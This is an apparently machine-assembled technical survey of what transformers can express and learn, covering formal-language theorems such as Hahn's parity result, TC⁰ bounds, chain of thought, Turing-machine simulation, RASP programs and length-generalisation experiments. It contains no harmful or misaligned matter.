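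Context-dependence clearly lowered probe accuracy, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 82.5% is an average over five probes, one of which failed completely and scored about 50%, so the other four averaged roughly 90%. The negative theorem doesn't explain the drop. The altered logic is one fixed language whose values anyone can compute, and the theorem doesn't rule out learning it, though it may be harder to learn.

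The models also needed examples showing how the equals sign works. The theorem assumes an oracle whose answers have a fixed meaning, but in a training text the equals sign is just another symbol. When the text contained only lines of the form a=b, the simple probe on the GPT-2 copy scored 50.5%. Adding b=a for each line left it at 50.3%. Adding a=a and b=b instead raised it to 92.7%, and adding all three gave the 98.8% in the table. As Wu and colleagues point out, English text doesn't supply such examples, since people don't write sentences like "corgis are corgis."

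Later work suggests that context-dependence is not a barrier in itself. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on 17-line programs in which each line sets a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the last line asks for one variable's value. Finding that value can mean following a chain such as w=j, j=k, k=2 for up to four steps. For much of training, the model mostly picked the number from the first or second line, which was right 56% of the time. It then learned to follow the chain and got over 99.9% of new programs right. With 26 variable names, ten digits and a fixed length, the task is far from the unlimited family in the negative theorem, but it is much closer to ordinary code than that family is.

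### Where English differs

Wu and colleagues proved that English isn't strongly transparent, using an example of referential opacity. Superman and Clark Kent are the same person, but "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false. Swapping the names changes whether the sentence is true, which couldn't happen if every expression had the same value in every context.

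They then tested the largest GPT-2 and a large version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, on pairs of sentences. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not, because she may not know that Gagarin was first. A probe got every pair right, but it could do so just by detecting verbs like "wants". When the researchers joined the two kinds of clause into one sentence, so that the verb no longer revealed the answer, accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT. Further training on up to 10,000 labelled examples didn't help, though with many more the scores approached 100%. These results cover two old models and a single phenomenon, and the models may represent equivalence in a way the probe couldn't detect.

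A more basic difference is that the value of a self-contained program depends only on its text, while the meaning of "that one" depends on what the speaker is pointing at. Merrill and colleagues list this among the ways their setting is simpler than natural language. They also consider authors who disagree. If a corpus includes every equation that at least one author would accept, a learner can't tell from an equation's presence whether its two sides mean the same throughout the corpus, even if it can ask unlimited questions.

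Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, put a number on what the missing context costs. They write M for the meaning a speaker intends, U for the words and C for the context, and split the uncertainty that the words leave about the meaning into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

Some of the uncertainty about what a speaker means would remain even for a listener who knew the context, and the context would clear up the rest. The greater the total uncertainty, the lower the best possible accuracy of any system that sees only the words, however much text it has trained on. In a test on Chinese television subtitles, where speakers often drop pronouns, the best possible accuracy at naming the intended pronoun was about 93%, and the models did little better than the 85% that a simple rule achieved.

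Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, so their limit is higher for a chatbot that can read the whole exchange. For a program that takes no input, the context adds nothing once the whole text is available, so the second term is zero. Their limit therefore doesn't apply to the cases that Merrill and colleagues' theorems fit most naturally.

### What people leave unsaid

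What people leave out of a text can carry meaning, as their assertions do. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat", because the listener can already infer it. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that if everyone avoided redundancy in this way, one could tell which sentences entail which from a perfect next-word predictor's probabilities. One sentence entails another when the second is as unlikely after the first as it would be after itself.

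Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested this on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The models' probabilities revealed entailment well above chance, and better models usually gave clearer results. But entailed sentences were mostly more likely than others, while the theory predicted they would be less likely. People repeat themselves, summarise and spell out conclusions far more than the theory allows. Sentences whose entailment depended on "and" or "or" were an exception and followed the original prediction.

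Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) prove in *Limits for learning with Language Models* that language models cannot learn entailment and consistency as logicians define them. They focus on statements about every member of a class. The obstacle resembles the one with M, since no finite number of cases establishes a claim about all of them. This doesn't contradict the 2022 proof, which assumes a model that has already learned the distribution of text perfectly.

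The same obstacle arises with program equivalence. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output, but many pairs have short proofs of equivalence. *OEIS-Equiv* (2026) pairs a familiar program with an unfamiliar equivalent, and the model has to write a proof that the two always give the same output. Today's models have little trouble writing correct code, but they fail at most of these proofs, even when a few standard steps would be enough. Because the proofs exist, the theorems about unknown constants can't explain these failures.

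The emulator in those theorems is a Turing machine with unlimited time and memory. A transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers, so it may be unable to compute an expression's value even if its training text contained everything needed to learn the rules.

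## Which formal languages can a transformer recognise in principle?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but a string can be any length. The two-state machine that recognises strings with an even number of b's reads one symbol per step, and each step needs the result of the one before. It takes four steps on abba and a thousand on a string of a thousand symbols, while a transformer with forty layers has forty rounds of computation for either string.

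A transformer could save rounds by working on different parts of the string at once. In the first round it finds whether each pair of neighbouring symbols contains an even or an odd number of b's, in the second it combines pairs into fours, and so on. Ten rounds cover 1,024 symbols and twenty cover about a million. The method works for any DFA, since a small table can record, for each state the machine might be in before a block, which state it reaches after it. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the string, so for any fixed number of layers this method fails on long enough strings.

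A transformer can do more in one round than combine pairs. It stores a vector, or list of numbers, at each position in the string. In every layer, each position takes a weighted average of the vectors at the positions available to it. The weight on each vector depends on how well it matches a query computed from the position's own vector. This step is called attention, and a layer has several attention heads that do it in parallel. A small network then processes each position separately. Whether one set of learned parameters can handle strings of every length depends on how the average is computed.

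### What Hahn proved

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads can recognise the language of strings with an even number of b's. In hard attention, each head puts all its weight on the single best match.

Hahn constructs strings that the model must get wrong. He fixes a small share of the symbols, say a tenth, choosing them so that they attract the heads in the first layer, which then ignore nearly everything else. He does the same for each later layer. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. So a long enough string contains a symbol that has no effect on the output. Changing that symbol from a to b changes the right answer but not the model's answer.

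The theorem holds whatever the size and precision of the weights, but it doesn't extend to every language. A hard-attention transformer can recognise the strings with no b's, because one head can attend to a b if there is one. With suitable information about positions, it can also recognise aⁿbⁿ by checking for a b in the first half or an a in the second. The Chomsky hierarchy is therefore a poor guide to what these models can recognise, since aⁿbⁿ needs a stack and the language the theorem rules out needs only two states.

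Real models use soft attention, which spreads some weight over every position. Hahn proved that in these models, changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the final vector by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Two long strings that differ in one b need opposite answers but have almost identical final vectors. If the output varies smoothly with the vector, the model must give both strings nearly the same probability, and its confidence falls towards chance as strings get longer. This limits the model's confidence but doesn't rule out high accuracy, since a model that gives the right answer a probability of 50.001% is still right.

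### A transformer that counts

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a soft-attention transformer that always gets the right answer. It has two layers with two heads each, and they set every weight by hand.

1. Every position averages over the whole string, counting each b as 1 and everything else as 0. There are five tokens with the marker, so the average is 2/5.
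2. Each position also stores its own number divided by the length: 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 or 4/5. The small network compares this with the average, and only position 2 finds a match and sets a flag.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. The difference between them is positive if the flagged position is odd and negative if it is even. Position 2 is even, so the string has an even number of b's.

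The construction correctly classified every test string of up to 1,000 symbols, but its confidence is tiny, as Hahn's result predicts. The difference in the last step shrinks in proportion to 1/n². For a string of 999 symbols it is at most 0.000002, so the model's probability is within about 0.0000005 of one half.

Chiang and Cholak used layer normalization to keep a transformer's confidence from falling as its input gets longer. This standard step divides each vector by its spread plus a small constant. If the constant is zero, normalization scales even the faintest signal up to full size, so the model can be as confident as its designer likes. Hahn's proof doesn't cover this case because the output no longer varies smoothly. In practice, programmers set the constant above zero to avoid dividing by zero, and confidence then falls with length again.

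### Circuits of fixed depth

To state limits for transformers in general, theorists compare them with circuits made of logic gates. A language is in the class TC⁰ if circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can recognise it at every input length, all with the same fixed depth. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow no faster than some power of the input length, and a simple procedure must generate the circuit for each length. In other words, TC⁰ contains the problems that enough processors can solve in a fixed number of rounds, if a processor can take a vote among any number of others in one round.

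Majority gates let a circuit count. One gate can test whether a string has at least one b, another whether it has at least two, and so on. The string abba passes the first two tests and fails the rest, and the circuit then checks that the last test passed is even-numbered. Without majority gates, the class is called AC⁰, and it doesn't include the language of strings with an even number of b's.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that transformers that answer immediately can recognise only languages in TC⁰, if the bits used to store each number grow with the logarithm of the string's length. That is enough bits to number every position in the string. Twenty bits, for example, can number a million positions. The proof replaces each layer with a fixed-depth circuit that computes attention's averages using majority gates, so a transformer with a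 fixed number of layers becomes a circuit of fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal expect similar limits for any design that is as parallel as the transformer.

Some regular languages are probably outside TC⁰. In one candidate, each symbol stands for a way of rearranging five cups, and the language consists of the strings that return every cup to its starting place. A DFA with 120 states recognises it, with one state for each order of the cups. Counting how often each rearrangement occurs isn't enough, because their order matters. Combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs works, but it needs more rounds for longer strings.

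The same is probably true of the language of true logical formulas, such as ((¬F) ∨ F). The small GPT-2 copy that Wu, Merrill and colleagues trained classified such formulas almost perfectly, but this doesn't conflict with the theorem, which covers formulas of unlimited size.

Both claims need the word "probably" because they assume that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve by a process like pairing. Most theorists believe this, but in August 2026 *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still listed as an open question whether TC⁰ differs even from P, the apparently much larger class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

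### An exact match for one kind of attention

The TC⁰ theorem gives only an upper limit. For one kind of hard attention, Andy Yang, David Chiang and Dana Angluin proved that transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the regular languages that can be described using concatenation, union and complement, without the star operator that means "repeat". Over the letters a and b, the language a\* is star-free because it contains every string except those with a b, but the set of strings with an even number of b's is not, because recognising it requires counting modulo 2.

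The equivalence holds if each head attends to the rightmost of the best matches, each position attends only to earlier positions, and the model has no position information. If a position can also attend to itself, the model recognises fewer languages. Adding signals that repeat along the string to the original setup, such as whether a position is odd or even, lets the model recognise more languages, including the strings of even length, but still not the strings with an even number of b's.

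Results like these can look contradictory when quoted without their conditions. Strobl and colleagues point out that "transformers cannot recognise parity" and "transformers can recognise parity" are both theorems, but about different kinds of transformer. The table gives the main results for models that answer immediately.

| Attention | Bits per number | Languages | Even number of b's? |
|---|---|---|---|
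| Single best match | unlimited | only languages in AC⁰ | no |
| Rightmost best match, earlier positions only, no position information | unlimited | exactly the star-free languages | no |
| Soft, or averaged over the best matches | constant | only languages in AC⁰ | no |
| Soft, or averaged over the best matches | growing with the logarithm of the length | only languages in TC⁰ | yes |

Constant precision matters because an even average over a string of length n gives each position a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero when n is large enough. A model that can't average over the whole string can't count the string's b's in one pass.

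### What writing out the steps adds

A model that writes intermediate tokens runs through all its layers again for each one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that this lets a transformer simulate any DFA, including the one for the five cups, by writing one state per input symbol.

On abba, the model first writes the starting state, "even", and then "even" and "odd" for the first two symbols. To continue, it needs the current state, which is the token it has just written, and the next symbol. It can find that symbol by using an average to track its position in the input. If a start marker counts as 1 and each written state as 0, their average shrinks with every state the model writes. Each input position has its own fraction, and attention retrieves the symbol whose fraction matches the average, here the second b. The small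 network then looks up the transition from "odd" on b, and the model writes "even". After the last a, it writes "even" again and accepts.

The power that a chain of thought adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a model can solve only problems that need very little memory if its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, or about ten steps for a thousand symbols. They found no concrete problem for which so few steps help. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter limit, that these models still recognise only languages in TC⁰.

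If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, the model can recognise every regular language and do anything else a Turing machine can do in linear time. Every language it can recognise is context-sensitive. It can recognise every context-free language only if they can all be parsed in roughly quadratic time, and the best known general algorithms take longer. When the grammar is supplied in the prompt, *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of steps needed for a string of length ℓ between ℓ^1.7 and ℓ^6.

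If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the input length, transformers recognise exactly the languages in P. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for that many steps is probably impractical.

The limits in these results assume only that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the total number of tokens. The positive results also assume that each attention head divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, that each position attends only to earlier ones, and that layer normalisation takes a slightly generalised form.

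### Simulating a Turing machine

A transformer can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited. Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinković proved this for a transformer with unlimited precision that receives the values i, 1/i and 1/i² at each position i. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved it without these position signals.

In their construction, each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. No token contains the whole tape, so to read a cell, the model adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, then finds the last step at which the machine was there and takes the symbol written at that step. Most such proofs use simplified attention, but Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof for the softmax attention that real models use.

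*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) compares the costs of these constructions. In the table, n is the input length, t is the number of steps the machine takes and s is the number of tape cells it uses.

| Construction | Bits per number | Tokens the model must see at once | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | grows with log t | n + t | about t |
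| Merrill and Sabharwal | grows with log t | n + t | about t |
| Li and Wang, earlier version | constant | about s | about t × s |
| Li and Wang, later version | constant | about s | about t × s^c, with c as small as desired |

Suppose a Turing machine takes a million steps and uses a thousand cells of memory. To simulate it, Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer generates about a million tokens and must be able to attend to all of them. Li and Wang's earlier transformer attends to only about a thousand tokens at a time but generates around a billion. Its context window works like a queue, with new tokens entering at one end and old ones dropping out at the other, so moving back one cell can require rewriting the whole memory.

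The later version divides the memory among several queues of increasing size, so the model rarely has to go through the large ones. The exponent c is 6k/K, where k is the machine's number of tapes and K is the number of heads multiplied by the number of layers. For two tapes and K = 6,000, which is realistic for a large model, c is 0.002, so the work per step hardly grows with memory.

### The objection that every real model is finite

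Every real model has fixed precision and a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Strictly speaking, this makes it a finite automaton, though an enormous one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 128,000, the number of possible full windows has about 601,000 digits.

A transformer with a maximum input length is a finite automaton in the same sense that a laptop is, and computer scientists still find it useful to ask which programs a laptop could run with more memory. Strobl and colleagues defend allowing inputs of unlimited length because a cap would make every language regular, and they add that context windows keep growing.

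Li and Wang's results answer the objection best, because the model's weights and numerical precision stay the same however long the input is. Only the context window has to grow, to one token more than the number of tape cells the Turing machine uses. A model with a given window could therefore run any Turing machine whose memory fits in it, if it had the right weights and enough time.

Idealisation also weakens the negative results. If each layer combined neighbouring blocks, forty layers could in principle track a DFA's state across about a trillion symbols, far more than any context window holds. The theorems about fixed depth therefore can't explain why a real model fails on fifty symbols. Transformers trained on strings of 2 to 50 symbols didn't learn to tell whether the number of 1s was even or odd, which Strobl and colleagues cite as a sign that the theory matters in practice. But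 Chiang and Cholak's construction classifies all those strings correctly, so the failure must come from training.

### Having the right weights and finding them

Chiang and Cholak tried to train a transformer with the same layers, heads and position signals as the one they had built, but none of the settings they tried worked. When they varied only the weight in their own solution that computes the average number of 1s, the error rose and fell so sharply that even a small change to that weight would have made the solution hard to recover. Training adjusts weights gradually in whichever direction reduces the error, so it is unlikely to find this solution.

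Impossibility proofs limit what training can achieve, since no training method can find weights that don't exist. But the TC⁰ limit applies only to a model that has to answer immediately. A reasoning model that first writes thousands of tokens can exceed it, if it has learned to write useful ones. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their positive results don't show that a model can learn to do so.

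Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, measured the gap between what a model can express and what it learns. They trained models with about a million weights to find the deepest bracket in a nested string and write out the opening brackets that lead to it. After training on strings of 32 bracket pairs nested 16 deep, the models got 99.8% of new strings of that kind right, so they had the capacity for the task, but they got none right at other depths.

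Training on a range of depths helped, and so did written steps that removed the irrelevant brackets one at a time. When Valle and Reid left a band of middle depths out of training, accuracy on those depths was 80.5% without written steps and 98.0% with them. Replacing the steps with rows of dots cut accuracy to 4.3%, so the improvement came from what the models wrote, not from the extra tokens. On depths greater than any in training, written steps raised accuracy only from 50.9% to 66.7%.

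## Do transformers trained on example strings learn the rule or a shortcut?

Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that recognises strings with an even number of b's, but they couldn't train one to do it. Other researchers have trained thousands of small transformers to see what they learn instead. Each model starts with random weights and is trained only on examples from one formal language, so it can't have learned the rule from a textbook, as a commercial chatbot may have.

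### Why researchers test on longer strings

Suppose a model trains on strings of up to 40 symbols, each labelled by whether it has an even number of b's. The model could learn to check whether the number of b's is even. It could instead learn a list of the even numbers from 0 to 40 and reject every string whose count isn't on the list. Both methods correctly label every string of up to 40 symbols, including those the model never saw in training, but the list method wrongly rejects a string with 42 b's.

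Two DFAs that agree on every string up to a certain length, which depends on how many states they have, agree on all strings. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves a similar result for transformers that store numbers with fixed precision. The idea is that strings up to that length are enough to take both models through every state they can reach. In practice nobody can check all of them, since there are over a trillion strings of 40 a's and b's. Researchers test a sample instead, so success on long strings is strong evidence that a model has learned the rule, but not proof.

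A system might fail on long strings only because it ran out of memory, as Rogers and Pullum warned. But a string of a few hundred symbols fits easily into a transformer's input. If another kind of network learns the rule from the same strings, the examples must have contained enough information to learn it.

### Fifteen tasks across the Chomsky hierarchy

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, using strings of 1 to 40 symbols for training and 41 to 500 for testing. They compared transformers with recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read one symbol at a time and update a vector of fixed size, much as a DFA updates its state. They also tested LSTMs, a kind of RNN that can count, and RNNs with a stack or a tape attached.

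In most tasks, the network had to produce an output string, such as the input reversed, because there is no general way to choose a finite set of illegal strings that teaches a network which strings a language excludes. The score is the percentage of output symbols that were correct. The table gives the best run of each type of network on six of the tasks. In Even Pairs, the network only has to check whether the first and last symbols match. In Cycle Navigation, it follows a series of moves around a circle of five positions.

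| Task | Guessing | Transformer | RNN | LSTM | RNN with stack | RNN with tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of b's | 50 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Even Pairs | 50 | 96.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cycle Navigation | 20 | 61.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 50 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Write a string twice | 50 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 |
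| Sort a string | 20 | 91.9 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

Delétang and colleagues counted 90% accuracy as success, a standard the RNN with a tape met on 11 of the 15 tasks and the transformer met on two, Even Pairs and sorting. The other networks roughly followed the Chomsky hierarchy, but the transformer didn't. It succeeded at sorting, which calls for a machine high in the hierarchy but can be done by counting how often each symbol occurs, yet it failed to determine whether a symbol occurred an even number of times, which a machine with two states can do.

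Delétang and colleagues suspected that transformers fail on longer strings because the signals marking each symbol's position take on unfamiliar values there. In one model, first-layer activity looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different at 150. Position signals can't be the whole explanation, since the order of the symbols doesn't affect whether the number of b's is even, and one of the five versions they tried had no position signals.

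### What changes when models have to reject near misses

The Chomsky hierarchy is about recognising languages, so experiments in which networks write output strings don't test it directly. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained networks to decide whether a string belongs to a language, using a collection of 18 languages they call FLaRe. The networks had about 64,000 parameters, trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, and were tested on strings of up to 500.

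Half of the examples were illegal strings. Butoi and colleagues generated half of these at random and made the rest by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols, usually only a few, in legal strings. In the language 01, 0101, 010101 and so on, a random string is obviously illegal, but 010110 differs from the legal string 010101 only in its last two symbols. A network that accepted every legal string and every edited one, and rejected only the random strings, would score 75%.

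The transformers averaged 72% on this language, compared with 97% for RNNs, and the best transformer scored 86%. That transformer did worst on illegal strings that were one or two edits away from a legal one, although many such strings had appeared in training. This comes close to pattern matching in the sceptics' sense, because the model's answer depended on how much a string resembled the legal ones.

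Some of the earlier findings changed. On Even Pairs, transformers averaged 99% and RNNs 60%, although the best RNN scored 100%. No network scored more than 93% on Cycle Navigation, which now required checking the string's format as well as the final position. But transformers still couldn't learn to recognise strings with an odd number of 1s. The best of 40 transformers scored 60%, while the best LSTM and RNN each scored 100%.

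### Running a machine in parallel

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied what a transformer does when it succeeds, starting from the method of combining neighbouring blocks of a string in pairs.

Suppose a ball is under one of three cups. The symbol a swaps the left and middle cups, and b swaps the middle and right cups. A DFA with three states tracks the ball. If the ball starts under the left cup, the string ababaaba moves it in eight steps to the middle, right, right, middle, left, middle, right and right.

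The pairing method instead works out, for each block, where the ball would end up from each possible starting place.

| Round | Block | From left | From middle | From right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ab (symbols 1–2 and 3–4) | right | left | middle |
| 1 | aa (symbols 5–6) | left | middle | right |
| 1 | ba (symbols 7–8) | middle | right | left |
| 2 | abab (symbols 1–4) | middle | right | left |
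| 2 | aaba (symbols 5–8) | middle | right | left |
| 3 | ababaaba | right | left | middle |

Each row in rounds 2 and 3 comes from applying one table and then another. In round 3, the first half of the string moves a ball from the left to the middle, and the second half moves it from the middle to the right. This gives the same answer as the eight-step method, but in three rounds.

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this for any DFA. In each layer, attention fetches the table for the neighbouring block, and the small network that follows combines the two tables. Many machines need even fewer layers. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that these machines can be broken down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that a symbol can reset, and one transformer layer can handle each of these parts. The three cups therefore need the same number of layers however long the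 string is, but for five cups the number probably has to grow with the string's length.

They then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines. Given a random string of 100 symbols, the model had to output the state after every symbol. It was trained on at most a million of the at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. For every machine, including those that track the order of five objects, the best of 20 models got over 99% right on new strings of the same kind. Machines in which the order of the symbols matters generally needed more layers. Training was unstable, and some models got worse as training continued.

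### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" for any solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string. The method in the table is a shortcut in this sense, and it gives the right answer for every string. A person who counts all the b's and checks whether the total is even also does so without using the two-state machine, but we would still say they understand the rule. If anything, counting is closer to the definition of the language than switching states at every b.

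People also use "shortcut" for a method that works only on inputs like those seen in training, and the trained models had this problem too. When Liu and colleagues changed how often 1s appeared in the strings, the model trained to track whether the number of 1s was even or odd became less accurate. It did badly on strings whose number of 1s had been rare in training. Attention probably counted the 1s correctly, and the small network then looked up whether the total was even. The number of 1s in a random string of 100 symbols is nearly always between 35 and 65, so training gave the network little or no chance to learn that 80 is even.

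Such a model has a correct parallel algorithm with an incomplete table. A network of fixed size can't store an entry for every possible number, so even a perfect version of this method would fail at some length. But a model that handles 50 1s and not 80, in a string it has room for, hasn't reached that limit. The models' accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. Randomly shifting the position signals during training reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it. LSTMs stayed at 100% accuracy in both tests.

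### Predicting which languages a transformer will learn

In 2021, Gail Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a small programming language made up of operations a transformer can perform. A line of a program can compute something from the symbol at each position, as a transformer's feed-forward network does, or collect information from other positions, as attention does. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

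This program, condensed from one by Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, accepts strings of a's and b's that contain "ab" somewhere:

```
a_before(i) = how many positions j have j = i-1 and symbol(j) = a
ab_here(i)  = symbol(i) = b  and  a_before(i) >= 1
total(i)    = how many positions j <= i have ab_here(j)
accept      = total(last position) >= 1
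```

On the string baab, a_before is 0, 0, 1, 1 at the four positions. Only the last position holds a b with an a before it, so the total is 1 and the program accepts. The program never uses the string's length, so a transformer that learned it from short strings would also be right on long ones.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on a task if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length. RASP-L is a restricted version of the RASP programming language, and it forbids arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of a string. The conjecture also requires training examples varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails elsewhere.

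Transformers generalised to longer sequences on all four tasks for which researchers found short programs. A model trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 60 numbers could write sequences of 150 almost perfectly, but it didn't generalise at all when the training sequences were all the same length. The models failed on three tasks for which the researchers had no simple program: addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and deciding whether a count is even. On addition and even counts, they did no better than guessing when inputs were just five tokens longer than those in training.

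In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a model to say whether 20 bits were all 1s, using only examples whose last five bits were 1s. A model could have fitted this data perfectly while ignoring those five bits, but theirs got every case right when one of them was changed to a 0. Searching the whole string for a 0 takes one line of RASP-L, less than a program that ignores the last five bits would need.

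Huang and colleagues turned the conjecture into a theorem, using a version of RASP called C-RASP that can count, add, subtract and compare. Their theorem is about an ideal learner that, for each n, sees the right answer for every string of up to n/2 symbols and chooses one of the simplest transformers that fit. If the rule has a C-RASP program, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is right on every string of up to n symbols. This is because the program limits how complicated the chosen transformers can be, which leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training strings are that long.

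Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program recognizes the strings with an even number of b's, because C-RASP can count the b's but can't check whether the count is even. There is also no program for the strings of a's, b's and e's in which the last symbol other than e is a b, though a DFA needs only two states to recognize them. A C-RASP program can look back a fixed distance or count over the whole string, but the last a or b could be any distance back.

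The predictions held up well in experiments. Huang and colleagues took 17 regular languages from earlier work, found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The models generalised to the longer strings on the 13 languages with programs but not on the other four. Huang and colleagues and *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) both note that the tasks the models failed lie in TC⁰, so the theorems about circuits do not predict these failures. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) extends the test to 125 regular languages and strings of up to 500 symbols, and gives a procedure that decides from a language's automaton whether a C-RASP program exists.

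Unlike the ideal learner, real training uses a sample of strings and doesn't search for the simplest model. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the training strings have to be. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, since a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations.

The results from FLaRe give some support to this doubt. A short program can recognize the language 01, 0101, 010101 and so on by checking that a string starts with 0, ends with 1 and never has the same symbol twice in a row, yet the best transformer scored only 86%. The model may have failed on positions it hadn't seen in training. Zhou, Huang and their colleagues placed each training string at a random point in the model's input, so that training covered every position the model would need later. Butoi and colleagues describe no such step,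 and their training strings had at most 40 symbols. Even with random placement, transformers didn't learn to tell even counts from odd ones, so unfamiliar positions don't explain that failure.

### Teaching a model to write or carry its state

A transformer that writes down its state after each symbol still has to find the next symbol in the input. To help, Zhou and colleagues put a different label before each symbol, so that 00110 became a0 b0 c1 d1 e0. The model wrote "+ c − d +", where + means an even number of 1s so far and − an odd number. Some models trained on strings of up to 30 symbols got every 50-symbol string right, as did all models trained on strings of up to 40.

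Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, explain why labels matter. Written steps in principle let a transformer simulate any Turing machine. But Kraus and colleagues proved that a model with a fixed set of symbols can recognise only languages in TC⁰ if its steps are ones a C-RASP program could write. Huang and colleagues' guarantee therefore can't cover harder problems, such as tracking five cups, even with written steps. With an unlimited supply of labels, a similar guarantee covers every Turing machine.

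They also designed a chain of thought that needs no labels for deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s. For 1101, which has three 1s, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", stopping after one more word than there are 1s. The last word is the answer. The model only has to compare two counts, which C-RASP can do, and never has to find a particular symbol. Transformers trained with this format on strings of up to 30 symbols stayed accurate up to 60, while those trained with an ordinary step-by-step format did not. On the five cups, labels kept tracking accurate up to about 1.7 times the training length, and also recording each change of value improved it further.

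Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, let a transformer carry its state instead. The model reads the input in small chunks. After each chunk, an added layer generates a short note, such as "tails", and another component turns the note into vectors that are added to the next chunk. This makes the model partly recurrent. They adapted Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters, to follow a series of coin flips and to track several variables as their values changed. They trained on problems of up to 10, 20 or 40 steps and tested on problems of up to 100.

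| Task and method | Trained to 10 steps | Trained to 20 | Trained to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, answer only | 54.7% | 57.5% | 59.6% |
| Flips, chain of thought | 12.4% | 38.1% | 64.4% |
| Flips, Thinking States | 98.4% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Variables, answer only | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Variables, chain of thought | 6.8% | 35.5% | 87.8% |
| Variables, Thinking States | 33.8% | 87.2% | 97.7% |

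All the models were perfect on problems of the lengths they had trained on. On longer flips problems, ordinary chain of thought did worse than guessing after training on 10 or 20 steps, presumably because many of its outputs didn't contain a valid answer. Thinking States did almost as well on longer flips problems as on the trained lengths, but for variables it needed training on up to 40 steps to come close.

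But these methods give the model more than example strings. Amos and colleagues trained on the correct note for each chunk, and Zhou, Kraus and their colleagues trained on complete chains of thought. Their models learned to carry out a rule whose steps they had been shown, which is easier than discovering the rule from labelled strings. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives the model less help. It repeats the same layers more times for longer inputs and trains only on the final answers. The resulting model generalises better than the baselines on deciding whether a count is even, copying and addition, but training still requires knowing how many steps each problem takes.

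Written steps can also lower accuracy. Valle and Reid trained small models to find the deepest bracket in a nested string. The models did better with written steps on depths between those seen in training, but on strings shallower than any in training, written steps cut accuracy from 39.6% to 21.6%. A shallower string has more brackets to remove before only the answer is left, so the model had to write a longer chain of steps than any it was trained on.

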